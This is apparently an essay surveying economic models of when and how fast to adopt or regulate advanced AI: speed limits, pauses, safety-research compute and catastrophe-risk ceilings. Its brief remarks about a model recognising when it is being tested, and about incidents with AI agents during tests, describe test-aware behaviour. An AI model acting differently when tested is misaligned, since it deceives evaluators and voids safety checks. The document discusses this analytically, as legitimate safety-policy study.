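In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, AI that improves faster can take longer to spread, because the potential damage grows along with its abilities and faster growth makes the distant future more valuable compared with the few years lost by waiting. The planner with the faster-growing AI starts adopting it sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but takes much longer to allow it into the most dangerous industries. This delay depends heavily on the 4% discount rate, which is barely above the 3.8% growth rate. At those rates, permanent damage counts as much as 500 years of damage at today's level, compared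 with 71 years when growth is 2.6%. In industries where the damage would be smaller than AI's output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

Gans objects that some harms can't show up in a laboratory. The effect of AI on education, for example, depends on how millions of students and teachers respond to it. If people can reverse adoption, learning by doing favours moving faster. In the two-period example, a planner should try the AI if the chance of harm is no more than 40%, even though using it loses value on average when that chance is above 25%. If adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes optimists more cautious and some pessimists bolder. At a 26% chance of harm, the planner would adopt the AI in just under half of the economy to learn more.

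This is a good argument for letting people use weak AI systems, whose failures are instructive and usually repairable. Gans mainly has harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks in mind. The argument gives little support for trying out a system that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson if it did. People need to learn about the most dangerous systems from tests, weaker models and small incidents before deploying them, which favours delay as long as researchers use the time well.

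### A speed limit for developers

Regulators usually don't know how a developer learns about its technology or how far its interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for the rule with the best worst-case result across these possibilities. In their model, the developer learns both by scaling up the technology and by waiting, knows at least as much as the regulator, and can't scale the technology back down.

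The developer's payoff is a convex transform of society's, meaning it rises more steeply as the outcome for society improves. For example, a company might receive all the gains but bear only a fifth of the losses. If a technology would either benefit society by 10 or cost it 10, society should go ahead only if the chance of harm is below 50%. The company would go ahead at any chance of harm below 83%, because it stands to gain 10 and lose only 2.

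The best rule is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the developer can scale the technology by each date. The regulator adjusts the cap as it learns more, setting it at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology. In the worst case, the developer knows nothing extra and goes as fast as the rule allows, so society does as well as the regulator could have done alone. If the developer goes slower, it must have learned something worrying or expect to learn something useful. A developer that is more eager than society to scale would slow down only for a reason that is good enough for society too.

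This works even if the two kinds of learning are statistically dependent. A side effect might appear only after both wide use and a long time, and a late discovery can change how earlier evidence should be interpreted. For example, if researchers discovered that a model could recognise when it was being tested, they would have to reconsider every test it had passed.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, of the rules with this guarantee, only the speed limit would never give a regulator reason to replace it partway through. This is useful because governments find it hard to bind their successors. But the rule can't help if a developer is less eager than society, which can happen when a company captures little of the gains. The regulator must also be able to measure the technology's scale and stop anyone who exceeds the cap. The model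 has only one developer, so it leaves out the races that Fudenberg and Koh study.

### How long to wait for safer AI

Waiting can make AI safer as well as better understood. Bostrom's 97% cutoff came from comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all, but his paper also works out the best launch date when safety research steadily lowers the risk. Waiting costs lives because about 2.5% of people now alive die each year in the model, and a successful launch would prevent most of those deaths. The wait that gives people now alive the longest life expectancy is

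t* = (1/r) × log[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are annual mortality before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, they should launch immediately. With a 50% risk today, the formula gives:

| Fall in risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
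| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 2% | none | 50% |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. Fast progress soon makes the AI safe enough, while very slow progress adds too little safety to make up for the people who die during the wait. The best wait is longest when the rate of progress is between these extremes.

The formula also implies that the risk level at which people should launch doesn't depend on the starting risk, as long as some waiting is worthwhile. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, that level is 19%, whether the risk started at 50% or 90%. Like the 97% cutoff, this figure leaves out future generations.

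Safety progress will probably be uneven. Bostrom expects it to be moderate until AGI exists, then very fast for some weeks or months because researchers can study the system itself. He expects it to stay fast for about another year, then slow as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years after the system exists but before it is fully deployed. Sometimes it is even worth speeding up the work before AGI to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner.

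Bostrom also adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The decision-maker initially considers seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely, so the average is 50%. Passing one test lowers the average to about 20%, and failing raises it to 80%. Launching early after repeated passes and waiting after failures is better than fixing the launch date in advance, because it makes use of the test results. But repeated passes would be weak evidence of safety if a dangerous system could recognise the tests.

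A pause could also backfire. Bostrom warns that if people paused too early and saw no benefit, they might refuse to pause later when it would help more. Development could move to armed forces or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. A leading company that pauses only until its rivals catch up avoids some of these problems, but leads are currently only a few months long. A world authority could pause for longer, perhaps much too long. If its leaders were never very old or very ill, each generation of leaders would have a selfish reason to postpone the launch again.

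### When slowing down lowers the total risk

In Bostrom's timing model, AI poses no danger until the launch. If AI is also dangerous during development, a slower pace can raise or lower the total risk, depending on how the danger responds to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model the hazard at each moment as proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ (zeta). Halving the speed doubles the time needed to reach the same capabilities, so it multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^(1−ζ).

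| ζ | How the danger responds to speed | Cumulative hazard at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all (pure state hazard) | Twice as high |
| 0.5 | Less than proportionally | 1.4 times as high |
| 1 | Proportionally (each step has a fixed risk) | Unchanged |
| 2 | More than proportionally | Half as high |

With the usual step hazard (ζ = 1), stopping avoids the remaining steps, but slowing down alone does not reduce the risk from them. Stopping still leaves people with the state hazard of the technology they already have, and if that hazard never fell, a catastrophe would be certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine repeatedly returning the world to 1924. Each replay might begin safely, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

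They also argue, much as Jones does, that people care more about safety as they get richer. If γ is greater than 1, their planner eventually spends enough on safety for the hazard to fall towards zero, and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. Faster growth brings that safer period closer, but in their example a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-term survival by only 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%.

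This argument applies when all technology speeds up together and the government responds sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show with a simple example that if safety improves on its own schedule, speeding up everything else can reduce the chance of survival to zero. People who want to slow AI down, including Amodei, worry that capabilities are outrunning safety work in this way.

### A ceiling and a deadline

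Gan describes four proposals by the AI Futures Project for slowing AI development. One would temporarily pause improvements to frontier models. Another would reserve at least 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research. A third would make companies use nine-month-old models for AI research. The last would limit the existential risk each company creates to 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

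Meeting a limit on monthly risk might take a long time, and the AI Futures Project estimates that a foreign rival would need only about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. Gan therefore asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly risk and to delay no new capability by more than a year. The answer depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody knows.

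In the model, a lab divides a growing amount of computing power among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. The hazard at each moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where F is the AI's capability, h is state hazard, k is step hazard per unit of progress and S is safety knowledge. Raising S by log 2, or about 0.69, halves both kinds of hazard.

The scenario runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly every intellectual task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The ceiling on the hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. Gan estimates that each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power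 goes to safety research, or 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, which is the 18 months at full speed plus a year's delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as estimated, no plan could meet the hazard ceiling within 30 months.

Learning first and developing later does keep both, if safety research is at least 69% as productive as estimated. For the first year, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8% at 69% of the estimated productivity, and to 2% at the full estimate. Between 57% and 69%, Gan leaves open whether any plan would work.

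Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The loss would be worst in the first 30 months, when they would get nothing. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as estimated, 7.5 months of learning would be enough. Customers would then lose only 4.1% over five years, though the risk would be 8% instead of 2%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be very valuable to customers.

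A smaller sacrifice by customers could also reduce the risk without delaying development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while capability research continues as before. If customers gave up about two months' worth of services during the same period, the risk would fall from 75% to 51%. An initial risk of 25% would fall to 14%.

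All these numbers describe a scenario based on judgments. The 75% risk, the 18 months and the year of permitted delay come from the AI Futures Project, which also judged that a system of outside safety assessments would lower the risk to about 40%. Gan uses that 40% figure to estimate the productivity of safety research, treating the system as a one-year pause at the start. Forecasters and AI researchers have given much lower risks than 75%. The plan also depends on early safety research still working on much stronger models. If half of that knowledge had become useless by then, safety research would have to be more productive than estimated.

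The results look much worse if safety research does nothing. Reserving computing power for customers and safety would then raise the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and forcing companies to use old models for research would raise it by about 17, because both rules keep the world exposed to dangerous models for longer. A year's pause at the start would still lower the risk by almost 5 points, because the first model is fairly safe and the lab's extra computing power would let it move through the dangerous levels faster afterwards. But Gan assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed (ζ = 1). If the hazard rose more steeply with speed, the faster development after the pause could cancel the benefit.

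Unlike Bostrom, Gan usually finds an early pause better than a late one. If AI is dangerous throughout development, safety knowledge gained at the start protects people at every later stage. A one-year pause at the start, with research computing moved to safety, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. If stronger models tripled the productivity of safety research and half of the early knowledge was lost, the best time to pause would be after nine months, but the risk would be only slightly lower than with a pause at the start (27% rather than 30%). The case for a late pause is strongest if AI is fairly safe until deployment, and the recent incidents with AI agents during tests are evidence against this assumption.

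A monthly ceiling on hazard can also allow a large total risk. At a hazard of 1% a month, the cumulative hazard over 30 months is 0.3, which gives a 26% chance of catastrophe. If three companies each ran that risk from separate causes, the total would be 59%. Gan's ceiling of 0.0492 a month is looser. Over 30 months it allows a cumulative hazard of 1.476, or a 77% chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−1.476)), slightly more than the 75% risk at full speed. The plan to learn first is far safer only because its hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end.

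A regulator who cared about total risk would do better to limit the cumulative hazard directly. The planner with γ = 2, who accepts at most a 14.3% risk of extinction even for unlimited wealth, could allow a cumulative hazard of up to 0.154. Over 30 months, that is an average of about 0.5% a month for the whole industry, or 0.17% for each of three companies.
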